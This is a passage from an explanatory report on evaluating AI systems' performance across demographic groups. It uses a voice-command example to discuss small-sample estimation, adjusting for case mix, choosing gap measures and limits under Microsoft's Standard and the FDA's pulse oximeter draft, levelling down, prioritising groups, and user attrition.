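1. Calculate each group's measured rate and its likely error, which is larger for smaller groups.
2. Describe each group by its traits, such as "group C", "female" and "over 75", and add a term for the exact combination. Other facts, such as the average length of a clip, can go in too.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the measured rates from these descriptions, giving more weight to rates with smaller errors.
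4. Penalise the model for every effect it uses, so that it keeps an effect only if the data support it. In symbols, it minimises Σ (predicted rate − measured rate)² ÷ variance + λ × Σ |effect|.
5. Choose λ by testing the predictions on data held out from the fit. With λ at zero, the model reproduces the measured rates, and with a very large λ it gives every group the same rate.

The researchers tested the method on 73,988 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, treating the rates in the full data as the truth and repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000. They divided the patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 people in the sample. Structured regression gave much more accurate rates than separate calculations for each group, especially for the small groups, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without becoming unreliable.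 Two classical techniques for pulling noisy rates towards an average were almost as accurate. The regression's main advantages over these techniques are that it provides intervals and can include information other than demographic traits.

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, developed a related method that needs only each group's measured rate, its number of cases and one estimate of how much individual results vary. It treats a group's true rate as a sum:

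true rate = level shared by everyone + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of this particular combination.

SureMap first estimates how large each kind of effect tends to be. If rates differ a lot by age and hardly at all by sex, it draws mainly on data from people of the same age. It chooses these sizes with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates how far the adjusted rates are from the true ones without knowing the true ones, so the team doesn't have to set any data aside. Finally, it calculates the most probable rate for each group. Large groups keep roughly their measured rates, while small groups' rates move towards the prediction.

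SureMap improves estimates most when several customers of the same model share their group results. In one test, a classifier trained on Californian census data predicted incomes in 50 other states and territories. With shared results, SureMap roughly halved the error of the group estimates in a typical state and improved them in all but two. In a speech recognition test with 20 simulated customers, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The researchers created those customers by sorting one collection of recordings by topic and shuffling half of them, so real customers may benefit less from sharing results. SureMap still outperformed the alternatives when the researchers varied the amount of shuffling.

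All these methods reduce noise by pulling the groups' estimates together, which can hide a defect. Suppose the team pulls group C's rate towards the overall 5.86% and assumes that group rates typically differ by 5 points. The weight on C's own data is 5² ÷ (5² + its squared standard error). With 40 commands, the standard error is 6.3 points and the weight is 0.38, so the estimate for group C falls from 20% to 11.3%. The 15-point gap shrinks to about 6 and falls within a 10-point limit. With 683 commands, the weight is 0.91 and the estimate is 18.8%. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards less disparity, and advise looking at intervals as well. Structured regression has a similar weakness, because its penalty tends to remove the effects of particular combinations, which are the reason for studying intersectional groups.

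More recent work suggests that using extra information about each test question helps more than pulling rates together. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers each. Moving the estimates towards a common average barely helped. But when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, the typical error fell from 8.2 points to 5.9. They grouped results by type of task, not type of person, but the voice-command team could try something similar. It could log a simple sign of failure for every command, such as whether the user immediately repeated it, and use the commands that people have checked to correct for the sign's errors.

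### When one group has harder cases

Suppose the team has collected enough data to be sure of the 15-point gap. It now notices that group C's commands come from noisy rooms more often than other groups' commands do.

| | Share of commands in noise | Failures in quiet | Failures in noise | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 3% | 13% | 5% |
| Group C | 60% | 11% | 26% | 20% |

A group's case mix is the mix of easy and hard cases it brings to a product. To see how much it matters, the team can apply group A's failure rate at each noise level to group C's mix of noise levels: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 13% = 9%. The difference in noise alone would raise A's rate from 5% to 9%, which accounts for 4 of the 15 points in the gap. The other 11 points remain when both groups face the same noise.

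The team could also keep C's failure rates and give it A's noise: 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 26% = 14%. Noise then accounts for 6 points of the gap, and 9 remain. The results differ because noise raises the failure rate of group C's commands by 15 points and that of group A's by 10. Both calculations are correct, but if the company tolerates gaps of up to 10 points, only the earlier one leaves a defect. The team should choose the calculation before it sees the results.

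When several conditions differ at once, a regression can adjust for all of them. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues gave two groups the same error rates under the same conditions, but added a condition that raised errors by about 11%. It affected 90% of the clips in one group and 10% in the other. A plain comparison found a significant gap 83.3% of the time, while a regression that included the condition found one 5.1% of the time.

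They count those findings as false positives, which is right when testing whether the recogniser performs differently for the groups under the same conditions. But the gap was real for people in the unlucky group, who still got about 8% more errors.

### Whether noise excuses part of the gap

Whether the 4 points due to noise count as a real gap depends on where the noise came from. If the team recorded group A in an office and group C in a busy community centre, the noise came from the test setup, and group C's users don't experience that difference at home. The team should subtract the 4 points or, better, record both groups again.

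If many people in group C live beside main roads or share small flats with large families, noise is part of their normal use of the product. They bought it to use at home, where one command in five fails. Subtracting 4 points would give the company credit for how well the product would work if these customers lived somewhere quieter. Herlihy and colleagues take the same view of poor audio quality. They call such factors "benign", but add that finding one doesn't lessen the harm, though it helps engineers choose a remedy. Whether a company may still count household noise among the "justifiable factors" in Microsoft's Standard is part of the question of how large a gap is acceptable.

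Work on noise could also narrow the gap by more than the 4-point figure. If engineers halved the failure rate in noisy rooms for everyone, group A's overall failure rate would fall from 5% to 3.7% and group C's from 20% to 12.2%, narrowing the gap by 6.5 points to 8.5. Group C would gain more because it has more noisy commands and a higher failure rate on them.

The adjusted gap is most useful for finding causes. In quiet rooms, group C's rate is 11% and group A's is 3%. Noise can't explain that 8-point gap, so engineers should look there for problems in handling the dialect itself. The defect report should still lead with the unadjusted 20%, because that is what users get.

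### When the best possible model has a gap

For some products, a gap would remain even if the model were as good as its information allowed. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from a blood test. Whichever group the patient is in, the best possible guess is wrong 5% of the time when the result is clear and 40% of the time when it is ambiguous. If 20% of results in one group are ambiguous, its error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. If 60% are ambiguous in another group, its error rate is 26%.

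No model that uses only this blood test can do better for the second group. The hospital could equalise the error rates only by making the model worse for the first group, which would help nobody. But it could give patients with ambiguous results another test.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show that even with unlimited and representative data, the best possible model does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the situations they analyse. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness.

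They start by drawing a causal graph of the information the model sees, the correct answer and the person's group. In some problems the information causes the answer, as when smoking causes a disease, and in others the answer causes the information, as when a disease causes a rash. Groups can differ in two basic ways in each type of problem.

| Situation | How the groups differ | Example | What accounts for the gap |
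|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Different information, but the same information means the same risk | One group smokes more | The information |
| Outcome shift | The same information means a different risk | One group works with a chemical that the records omit | The risk score |
| Label shift | The condition is more common in one group but looks the same | A disease runs in one group's families | The correct answer |
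| Presentation shift | The condition is equally common but looks different | A rash is harder to see on dark skin | The risk score |

The last column holds for the best possible model. For outcome and presentation shift, that model must use each person's group, because the same smoking history or photo means different things in different groups, but for label shift it must not. A team that adjusts for the wrong thing can fail to explain a gap or wrongly dismiss it.

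Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to test whether some factor accounts for a group's gap. The team weights each person in the whole test population in proportion to the probability that someone with their value of the factor belongs to the group. If group C has more noisy commands, for example, noisy commands from everyone count for more. The team then subtracts the population's weighted error rate from the group's own error rate. A result near zero means that the factor accounts for the gap. This method generalizes the noise calculation and can handle many factors at once.

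The researchers tried it on two prediction tasks with US census data. A model predicted high income better for some racial and ethnic groups than for others, partly because the information about them differed. For enrolment in public health insurance, the information mostly didn't explain the gaps, and giving the model each person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group. Adjusting for the same kind of factor can therefore be reasonable in one task and misleading in another, even with the same population.

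This result gives the voice-command company only a weak excuse. The best possible recogniser would presumably understand group C about as well as other speakers of the dialect do, and they seldom mishear "turn off the kitchen lights". A dialect resembles presentation shift because the same words sound different, and the remedy is a model that has learned those sounds. The excuse is much stronger for medical risk or loan repayment, where nobody could predict every outcome correctly.

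Pfohl and colleagues also warn that controlled comparisons can mislead when a model is far from the best possible. Suppose the company trained its recogniser almost entirely on quiet recordings, so that in noise it fails equally often for every dialect. Adjusting for noise would make the gap between dialects disappear, even though the company's choice of training data caused the gap and better data would fix it.

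### Data that leave people out

Both the plain comparison and the controlled one can mislead if the data don't represent the people the product is for. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model can look well calibrated for every group in the data and still be wrong about the wider population if a case's chance of entering the data depends on both its outcome and the person's group or other traits. To correct for this, a team has to know or assume how cases got into the data, and it can't confirm an assumption from the data alone.

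Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct a biased sample. Kawano and colleagues took 68,371 responses that users of AI chat models had rated, and drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear. Estimates of satisfaction stayed too low as the samples grew. The confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true one less and less often.

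A company that checks mainly the commands users complain about creates a similar bias, and overstates failures most for the groups that complain most. Usage logs understate failures when badly served people give up on the product, and no adjustment for noise corrects for their absence. The team would have to find some of the people who left and ask them to try the product again.

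## How large a gap is acceptable

The voice-command team has found that group C's failure rate is 15 points higher than group A's. To decide whether that is too much, the company has to choose which measure of the gap to limit, then set the limit. Group C's failure rate is also four times group A's, and its success rate is 16% lower. A product can pass a limit on one of these measures and fail a limit on another.

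### Five measures of the same gap

The table shows five common measures for two pairs of groups. The first pair has error rates of 0.02% and 0.2%, and the second pair is groups A and C, with error rates of 5% and 20%.

| Measure | Calculation | 0.02% and 0.2% | 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | Higher error rate − lower error rate | 0.18 points | 15 points |
| Ratio of errors | Higher error rate ÷ lower error rate | 10 | 4 |
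| Ratio of successes | Lower success rate ÷ higher success rate | 0.998 | 0.84 |
| Worst-group performance | Highest error rate of any group | 0.2% | 20% |
| Spread across groups | Standard deviation of the groups' error rates | 0.09 points | 7.5 points |

By the ratio of errors, the first pair has the larger gap. By every other measure, the second pair does.

Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on the error. Suppose a phone fails to recognise its owner 0.02% of the time in one group and 0.2% in another. Someone who unlocks it 50 times a day is turned away about once in 100 days in the first group and once in 10 days in the second, and probably doesn't mind either. If these are the rates of false matches in a police search, the factor of 10 is more alarming, because an innocent person in the second group is ten times as likely to become a suspect whenever the police run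 a search. The 0.18-point difference makes this look negligible, but it amounts to 1,800 extra false matches over a million searches.

The ratio of successes makes gaps look small in any product that mostly works, because two success rates near 100% always have a ratio near 1. The ratio of errors can make gaps in such a product look large, and it can rise even when the product improves for every group. Suppose a new version of the recogniser cuts the failure rates of groups A, B and C from 5%, 12% and 20% to 2%, 6% and 12%. The largest difference falls from 15 points to 10, but the ratio of errors rises from 4 to 6. A company whose only limit was a maximum ratio of errors of 5 would have to reject the new version.

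According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST was looking in 2022 for a way to measure bias in face recognition without scoring an algorithm that made almost no errors in one group and few in another worse than an algorithm that was less accurate for both. The agency found no perfectly suitable measure.

### One score for many groups

Comparing n groups in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is three for three groups and 1,225 for the fifty groups in NIST's tests. Anyone who wants a single score has to combine these comparisons using what Lum and colleagues call a meta-metric. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) divide the work into three choices: how to compare groups, whether to give some comparisons more weight, and how to combine the results. They observe that most research on intersectional groups uses the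 worst disparity without discussing alternatives.

Whether a team measures the largest gap between groups or the average gap can change which model looks fairer. Suppose one model fails 5% of the time for four groups and 16% for a fifth, while another fails 4% of the time for two groups and 13% for the other three. The second model looks fairer by the largest gap, which is 9 points, compared with 11 for the first. But the first looks fairer by the average gap over all ten pairs of groups, which is 4.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the second. Monnier and colleagues suggest that reducing the worst disparity may be the right aim in healthcare, while other settings may call for broader parity.

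NIST publishes several measures of the gap instead of choosing one. For each algorithm, its *FRTE Demographics* gives the best and worst groups' error rates, the ratio between them, the worst rate divided by the average, and two measures of spread, including the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. NIST calculates the average as both an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean. The choice matters because the worst rate divided by the arithmetic mean of n groups' rates can never exceed n, however unequal the groups are, while the worst rate divided by the geometric mean (the nth root of the n rates multiplied together) has no upper limit.

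In 2022, NIST's leading candidate for a summary measure was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. A score of 1 would mean equal rates. The improved recogniser still scores worse than the old version on this measure, at 2.3 compared with 1.9. The measure is also undefined if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero, and teams testing small groups will often have this problem. Howard (2022) listed it as an outstanding question in slides about a draft international standard.

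That standard is now ISO/IEC 19795-10, which two international standards bodies published jointly for face recognition and other biometrics (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers differences and ratios for comparing two groups, and the geometric-mean measure and the Gini coefficient for comparing more than two. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that the standard does not prescribe any single fairness score. The standard also sets no limit on the size of a gap, leaving that to regulators and buyers. It doesn't apply to software that guesses gender or age, so it would not cover the products in *Gender Shades*. ISO/IEC registered a project for a new edition in January 2025.

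The lack of an agreed score complicates product certification. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reported on research by academic partners and Fime, a company that tests other companies' products, which concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* compares 19 metrics under varied conditions and recommends choosing one according to the type of bias. Fime has a commercial interest in finding that testing requires expertise, because it sells that expertise. But a separate paper with almost the same title, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), also found that verdicts on the same face recognition models changed with the metric, and proposed an index of how much the metrics disagree.

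With so many measures available, a vendor can choose a flattering one. In NIST's July 2022 results, where a score of 1 means perfect equality, an algorithm from Corsight scored 1.01 for false negatives and 20.63 for false positives. Corsight announced that its false match rates for men and women were equal between Black and white test groups. That may well be true, and 20.63 wasn't unusual, since scores for false positives ranged from about 6 to over 300 at the time. But buyers who read only the announcement would not learn that the algorithm's worst-served group had about 20 times the typical rate of false matches.

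Teams can partly fix this by choosing the measure before the test. ISO/IEC requires testers to write a plan that names the groups, the measures and the size of gap they are interested in. The voice-command team should also report each group's rate, which readers can use to calculate any of the summaries but can't recover from a summary.

### Microsoft's Goal F1, step by step

Goal F1 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, on quality of service, shows how a company can turn a measure into a requirement. The table applies the goal's first eight steps to the voice-command product. The limits in the fourth row come from the earlier examples.

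| Step | What the team has to do | Voice-command product |
|---|---|---|
| F1.1 | Identify and prioritise groups at risk of worse service, by single traits and by combinations | Groups B and C, and speakers over 75 in group C |
| F1.2 | Check whether its data include these groups, and collect more where they don't | Record more speakers from B and C |
| F1.3 | Define the evaluation, including the metrics, the test data and any components to test separately | Task failure rate for the product, word error rate for the recogniser |
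| F1.4 | Set any minimum performance level for all groups and a maximum difference between groups | At most 10% of any group's commands fail, and no two groups differ by more than 10 points |
| F1.5 | Test the system against these criteria | B misses the minimum at 12%, and C misses both criteria |
| F1.6 | Reconsider the design, including the training data and algorithm | Train on more speech from B and C, some of it noisy |
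| F1.7 | Document "justifiable factors" behind any remaining shortfall | Record how much of the gap is due to noise |
| F1.8 | Document the results and decide how often to test again | Repeat the test for every release |

A ninth step covers what the company tells its customers.

Group B's failure rate is only 7 points above group A's, so B would pass a maximum difference of 10 points, but it fails the minimum level, the other criterion in F1.4. Under F1.4, a team can also express the maximum difference in relative terms. If the voice-command company had allowed no group more than twice the failure rate of another, B would have exceeded that limit, at 2.4 times A's rate.

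A redesign can meet one criterion before the other. Halving the failures in noisy rooms would reduce the gap to 8.5 points, which is within the maximum, but group C's failure rate of 12.2% would still be too high to meet the minimum performance level. Under F1.6, the team would have to keep working on the product.

Microsoft requires teams to document "the target maximum" difference in performance between groups, but only "any target minimum performance level", which seems to let a team set no minimum. Without one, a product that failed on half the commands from every group could still meet its fairness criteria, although a separate goal requires evidence that the product is fit for purpose.

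Choosing the numbers is harder than choosing the measures. The voice-command company can start from its existing 6% limit on the average. It needs a reason to accept more than that for group C, whose users paid the same price. Requiring 6% for every group immediately might delay the product's release for a long time. The company could adopt a 10% limit now and set a date for reaching 6%, as long as it records that 10% is what the engineers can achieve this year, not what users should have to accept.

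The company could list household noise as a justifiable factor, since Microsoft's own example for speech recognition is "background noise". But F1.7 requires teams to explain a shortfall and has no provision for excusing one that has been explained. If noise accounts for 4 of the 15 points, the team should record that and still count group C as having missed both limits. If training on noisy recordings would help, the team should treat the noise as a design problem to work on under F1.6 before calling it a justification.

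F1 is less clear about what happens when the redesign doesn't work. A separate goal, on human oversight, requires teams that miss a release criterion to agree on a plan with reviewers for managing the shortfall. F1 has no equivalent step, so a team could document the gap, tell customers and ship. It also warns that reducing differences "may appear to affect system performance" and that the right trade-off is seldom clear. It tells teams to get legal advice on their approach.

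These steps follow the 2022 version of the Standard, and Microsoft's teams may have used different wording since the 2026 reorganisation. The 2022 text is still a useful model for a company writing its first requirement, provided the company makes the minimum level compulsory.

### Numerical limits from a regulator

Regulators can set limits on acceptable gaps themselves when they know how errors affect people. For example, some pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, are less accurate on darker skin, especially when oxygen is low. A reading that is too high can hide a patient's need for treatment.

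In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed limits on this difference. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends testing a new device on at least 150 healthy volunteers while a laboratory lowers their blood oxygen, and comparing its readings with blood samples. At least a quarter of the volunteers should come from each of three bands of the Monk skin tone scale, 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. The device should meet three criteria:

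1. The root mean square error over all volunteers is below 3%. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count heavily.
2. The average error differs between any two of the skin-tone bands by less than 3.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher.
3. The same limits hold for people 100 units apart on a scale of skin colour that an instrument measures where the sensor touches the skin.

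The last criterion guards against labelling errors from judging skin tone by eye. The limit is presumably stricter for higher saturation because doctors often decide in that range whether to give oxygen.

In the terms of Goal F1, these are a limit on the overall average and a maximum difference, with no separate minimum for each group, so large errors in one group could go undetected. The FDA recommends that each skin-tone band supply at least 30% of the readings. If the darkest band supplied only 30% and the other readings had a root mean square error of 2%, the error for the darkest band could reach 4.5% before the overall figure reached 3%. The limit on differences might not catch this, because readings that are far too high and far too low can cancel out, giving an average error of zero.

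The proposal is also stricter in that the manufacturer has to prove the gap is small. The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference has to be below the limit, not just the measured difference. If the voice-command company applied this rule to its 10% limit, a group with few test commands could almost never pass. A group with 35 commands would pass only if none failed, and a group with a true failure rate of 8% would need about 860 commands for an even chance of passing. The rule removes the advantage a company gets from testing small groups poorly under the usual practice, in which a product passes unless someone demonstrates a gap.

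*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* shows how much the choice of limits matters. The researchers tested 34 oximeters and judged each on results from 24 people.

| Criteria | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| 2017 ISO standard: overall error of 4% or less | 28 |
| 2013 FDA guidance: overall error of 3% or less | 22 |
| Expected ISO criteria, which include skin-tone differences | 21 |
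| Expected FDA criteria | 1 |

The 33 devices that did not pass in the last row did not necessarily have large gaps, because proving that a gap is small takes far more than 24 people. More devices passed when the researchers used larger groups. Eleven of the 34 did overestimate oxygen more on dark skin than on light skin. Eighteen could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included, which supports the larger trials the FDA wants.

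The FDA still lists the guidance as a draft that is not for implementation. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, and a manufacturer could propose another way to show that its device is accurate.

### Closing a gap from the top

The voice-command company could bring group C within 10 points of group A without helping anyone in group C, by raising group A's failure rate from 5% to 10%. That would cause 450,000 more failures a week. Lowering group C's rate from 20% to 15% would narrow the gap by the same amount and prevent 10,000 failures a week. Philosophers call the first method levelling down, and they use it as an objection to the view that equality is valuable in itself.

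A team can accidentally narrow the gap by making results worse for group A. Monnier and colleagues note that methods for making a model fairer often build a fairness measure into the objective that training optimises. If that measure is the difference between groups, worse results for group A lower the penalty just as much as better results for group C, and they are usually easier to produce. The second aim in F1.6, "minimizing performance differences", also allows this.

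A pulse oximeter could meet the FDA's draft criteria by becoming less accurate for one group. Suppose an oximeter reads correctly on average for light skin and 2 points too high for dark skin, and individual readings vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Above 85% saturation, the 2-point difference exceeds the limit, so the device fails. A redesigned sensor that reads 2 points too high for everyone has no difference between groups, and its root mean square error is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points, so it passes. The redesign makes readings worse for patients with light skin without improving them for patients with dark skin. If the FDA also required the average error to be within 1 point for each group, both devices would fail.

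A minimum level doesn't reward levelling down, because it limits only the highest failure rate. Making the product worse for group A can't bring group C's rate below 10%, so the team has to improve the product for group C. A maximum difference limits the highest rate minus the lowest, which also falls when the lowest rate rises.

The minimum still allows levelling down, though. Group A's failure rate could rise from 5% to 10% and still meet it. In this product, the 6% limit on the average would prevent that, but only because group A gives nine-tenths of the commands. If the best-served group were small, its results could get much worse with little effect on the average. A simple safeguard is a rule that no group's failure rate may rise between releases by more than chance would explain.

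The minimum also doesn't limit gaps among groups that meet it. If group A's commands failed 1% of the time and group C's 9%, both would pass, yet group A's result would suggest that the company could do much better for group C. A maximum difference is useful here because exceeding it would prompt an investigation. If the investigation shows that the company could close the rest of the gap only by making performance worse for group A, it should leave the gap open and record why.

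That advice assumes that group C gains nothing when group A's service gets worse, which is true of kitchen lights but not of situations where people compete. If an employer uses the recogniser to transcribe job interviews, group A's clearer transcripts put group C's candidates at a disadvantage even if group C's transcripts meet the minimum. Because the gap itself does harm, the employer needs a strict limit on it as well as a minimum. If the recogniser can't meet both, the employer should stop using it to compare candidates, even though group A's candidates would lose an advantage.

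## Weighing a gap against the makeup of the user base

Groups B and C both exceed the voice-command company's 10% limit, and the team can afford only one project. Its engineers have found three that would cost about the same.

| Project | Failures prevented a week | Failures prevented per user a week |
|---|---|---|
| Cut group A's failure rate from 5% to 4.5% | 45,000 | 0.05 |
| Cut group B's from 12% to 9% | 24,000 | 0.3 |
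| Cut group C's from 20% to 10% | 20,000 | 1 |

The project for group A prevents the most failures because the group is so large, but it spares each user only one failure every 20 weeks. The project for group C spares each user one failure a week.

### Four rules for choosing

If the team wants to prevent as many failures as possible, it should choose group A. The best argument for this rule is that it treats everyone alike. A failed command is the same nuisance whoever spoke it, so a team needs a reason to prevent 20,000 failures when it could prevent 45,000. Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to, and wanted only the lowest expected number of failures, would also choose group A.

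The rule's weakness is that it adds up tiny benefits as if they were one large one. Hardly anyone in group A would notice one fewer failure every 20 weeks. Repeated failures may also do more harm than isolated ones, because people learn not to rely on the product. If harm grows with the square of a user's average weekly failures, and every user still counts equally, the order of the projects reverses. The project for A removes 900,000 × (0.5² − 0.45²) = 42,750 units of harm, the one for B removes 80,000 × (1.2² − 0.9²) = 50,400, and the one for C removes 20,000 × (2² − 1²) = 60,000.

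Another rule is to choose the project that helps each affected person most, which is group C's. Nobody in group A loses as much by waiting as a typical user in group C does. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Tooley and colleagues, 2023) describes work of this kind at Apple. The researchers surveyed 61 people who stutter, many of whom wanted to use speech recognition but found that it cut them off or misunderstood them. They used recordings from 91 people who stutter to develop changes that made a consumer recogniser cut speakers off 79.1% less often and lowered its word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%. Few users stutter, so this work would probably rank low on a list ordered by total failures prevented. But the per-person rule ignores how many people benefit, so it would put a project that saved 50 people two failures a week each ahead of one that saved 20,000 people one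 each.

The team could also help the worst-served group first, which again means group C. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle for society as a whole. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, apply it to machine learning, treating accuracy as a resource to share out. They cite Rawls's argument that this arrangement is stable because minorities have reason to consent to it. They also list objections, including that the principle is extremely averse to risk and that counting everyone's welfare with diminishing returns, as the calculation with squares does, could serve instead.

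The worst-first rule goes wrong when the worst-served group is hard to help. If the same money could cut group C's failure rate only from 20% to 19%, the project would prevent 2,000 failures a week, and a team following the rule would still choose it over preventing 24,000 in group B. A minimum performance level limits the problem, because the team can turn to group B once group C's failure rate has fallen to 10%.

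The last rule multiplies the severity of each group's problem by the number of people it affects. Considering both is appealing, but the result depends heavily on the severity scale. Group A has 45 times as many users as group C, so if severity runs from 1 to 5, group A always ranks first. If the team instead gives group A a zero because it meets the 10% limit, and rates B's problem 2 and C's 5, then B ranks first with 160,000 points to C's 100,000. Group C would rank first only if its problem were rated more than four times as severe as B's. The rule also ignores how much of the problem the project would solve.

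Of these three projects, group C's has the strongest case. Choosing it over group B's leaves 4,000 more failures a week, less than 1% of the product's total, and choosing it over group A's leaves 25,000 more, or about 4%. But it halves the number of failures for the people with the worst service and brings their group to the limit. If it could cut group C's rate only to 19%, group B's project would be the better choice.

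### How product teams rank groups

The practitioners Madaio and colleagues studied had no settled rule for such choices. The researchers interviewed a product manager from each of the ten teams for 30 to 60 minutes, then invited the teams to two 90-minute workshops on planning a disaggregated evaluation. Seven teams completed both workshops.

Every team in the workshops listed more kinds of affected people than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked the teams how they would set priorities. This question provoked the most discussion of any part of the workshops, and the teams reached little agreement. They were choosing which groups to test rather than which gaps to fix, but a team is unlikely to fix a gap it hasn't measured. They gave four kinds of reasons for their choices.

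Several participants wanted to start with the groups that suffer the most severe harm, but many teams had no process for asking those groups about their experience and would have had to guess. One participant proposed multiplying the harm by the group's share of users. Madaio and colleagues warn that such calculations can put large groups ahead of smaller ones that may be more marginalised. A participant on another team asked how to balance "a very severe problem for a small group" against a milder one for many people.

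Teams also favoured groups they already had data on or worked with, and three of the seven considered how easily they could fix a gap. One participant gave the example of British English, where the team could improve performance quickly, though the researchers doubted that its speakers were getting especially bad service. Ease does deserve some weight, since a team that can fix two gaps with the effort of one should usually do so. But a company tends to have data on the people it has served in the past, so ranking groups by available data repeats its earlier choices about whom to serve.

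Some teams considered the publicity each gap might attract, by imagining a newspaper headline about it or asking whether a user's complaint might go viral. This can lead teams to prioritize a group that the gap seriously harms. One participant thought that poor service for speakers of African American English would rank high for harm and medium or high for publicity. But this approach helps only people who can attract attention. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, similarly complained in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* that, in her experience, companies often respond only to the loudest voices, and problems linger for groups that have no contacts at the platforms.

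Teams ranked groups by their importance to customers and markets. One participant objected that being "customer obsessed" shouldn't mean talking only to white men in corporate America. Participants on almost every team said their companies sorted markets into tiers and launched in the most valuable first. One team started its text-prediction product with English in the United States and Canada, then worked down through three tiers of languages, mostly in order of business opportunity.

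A product manager on that team said that if the feature makes people more productive, and speakers of a third-tier language get it two years late, the "opportunity gap will keep widening". Launching in tiers could let a team learn which groups are at risk in one market before it enters the next, but the launches these participants described did not appear to depend on disaggregated evaluations. If testing follows the same order as launches, speakers of a third-tier language will also wait longest for anyone to measure how well the product works for them.

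The study is small, and six of the seven workshop teams worked on language products. It records what people said they would consider, not what they later did. None of the teams discussed the workshop topics between the two sessions, which were two to six weeks apart. But the researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. If even they considered headlines and market value, teams less interested in fairness probably give these factors at least as much weight.

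### When badly served users leave

Rules that count people treat the number of users in each group as fixed, but those numbers depend partly on how well the product works. Suppose that nobody joins and that each month the share of a group's users who leave equals the product's failure rate for that group. Group A, which starts with 900,000 users and has a 5% failure rate, would have 900,000 × 0.95¹², or about 486,000, left after 12 months.

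| Group | Users now | Users after a year | Share now | Share after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 486,000 | 90% | 96.3% |
| B | 80,000 | 17,300 | 8% | 3.4% |
| C | 20,000 | 1,400 | 2% | 0.3% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 505,000 | 100% | 100% |

The aggregate failure rate has fallen from 5.86% to about 5.28%, although the engineers have fixed nothing. The ranking of projects has also changed. The project for group A would now prevent about 24,300 failures a week and the one for group C only 1,400, so A's advantage has grown from a factor of about 2 to about 18. If a team ranks projects by the number of failures they prevent, the case for helping group C gets weaker the longer the team neglects it.

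New users slow this decline but don't prevent it. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) gives a formula for where each type of user settles in a theoretical model:

number of users = newcomers per period ÷ chance of leaving per period.

If 90% of the voice-command product's newcomers come from group A, 8% from B and 2% from C, the user base settles in the proportions 0.90/0.05, 0.08/0.12 and 0.02/0.20. Group C then makes up about 0.5% of users, a quarter of its share of newcomers.

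Hashimoto and colleagues studied what happens if the company also retrains its model on data from the users who remain. One simulation began with two groups of equal size for which the model was about equally accurate, and users left in proportion to the model's errors. Small random differences made one group shrink slightly. The retrained model was then more accurate for the larger group, so more of the smaller group left, and after 500 rounds almost none of them remained.

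Their remedy is to train the model on its worst failures instead of its average error. Loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. The method sets a threshold η and minimises the average of max(loss − η, 0)², so examples with a loss below η are ignored and those with the highest loss count most. The team doesn't need to know which group anyone belongs to. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that would otherwise have shrunk. But the method can't distinguish a badly served minority from mislabelled or malicious data, and the researchers consider it unsuitable for decisions such as loans.

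*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows mathematically that some common fairness constraints can make a group's share of the user base shrink faster, and that a constraint has to equalise whatever makes people leave. For example, if group C's users leave because their commands fail, equalising word error rates won't keep them.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method with people. They trained next-word suggestion systems on collections of tweets with different shares of African American English, then had 1,000 online workers retype tweets with the systems' help. For tweets in African American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Results for standard English fell slightly. This supports the idea that better suggestions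 make people more willing to stay, but the study measured survey answers rather than whether people stayed or left. The researchers also assigned workers to a dialect regardless of how they spoke, and they simulated the changes over time.

Studies of real products offer some support. In *StepWrite* (2025), several non-native speakers gave up on Microsoft Word's voice commands because they misfired so often. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), based on a month of use in people's homes, reports that errors in important requests, such as those for health information, frustrate people more than errors in entertainment requests and lead them to make important requests less often. The company would still count these people as users, even though they relied on the assistant less for important requests.

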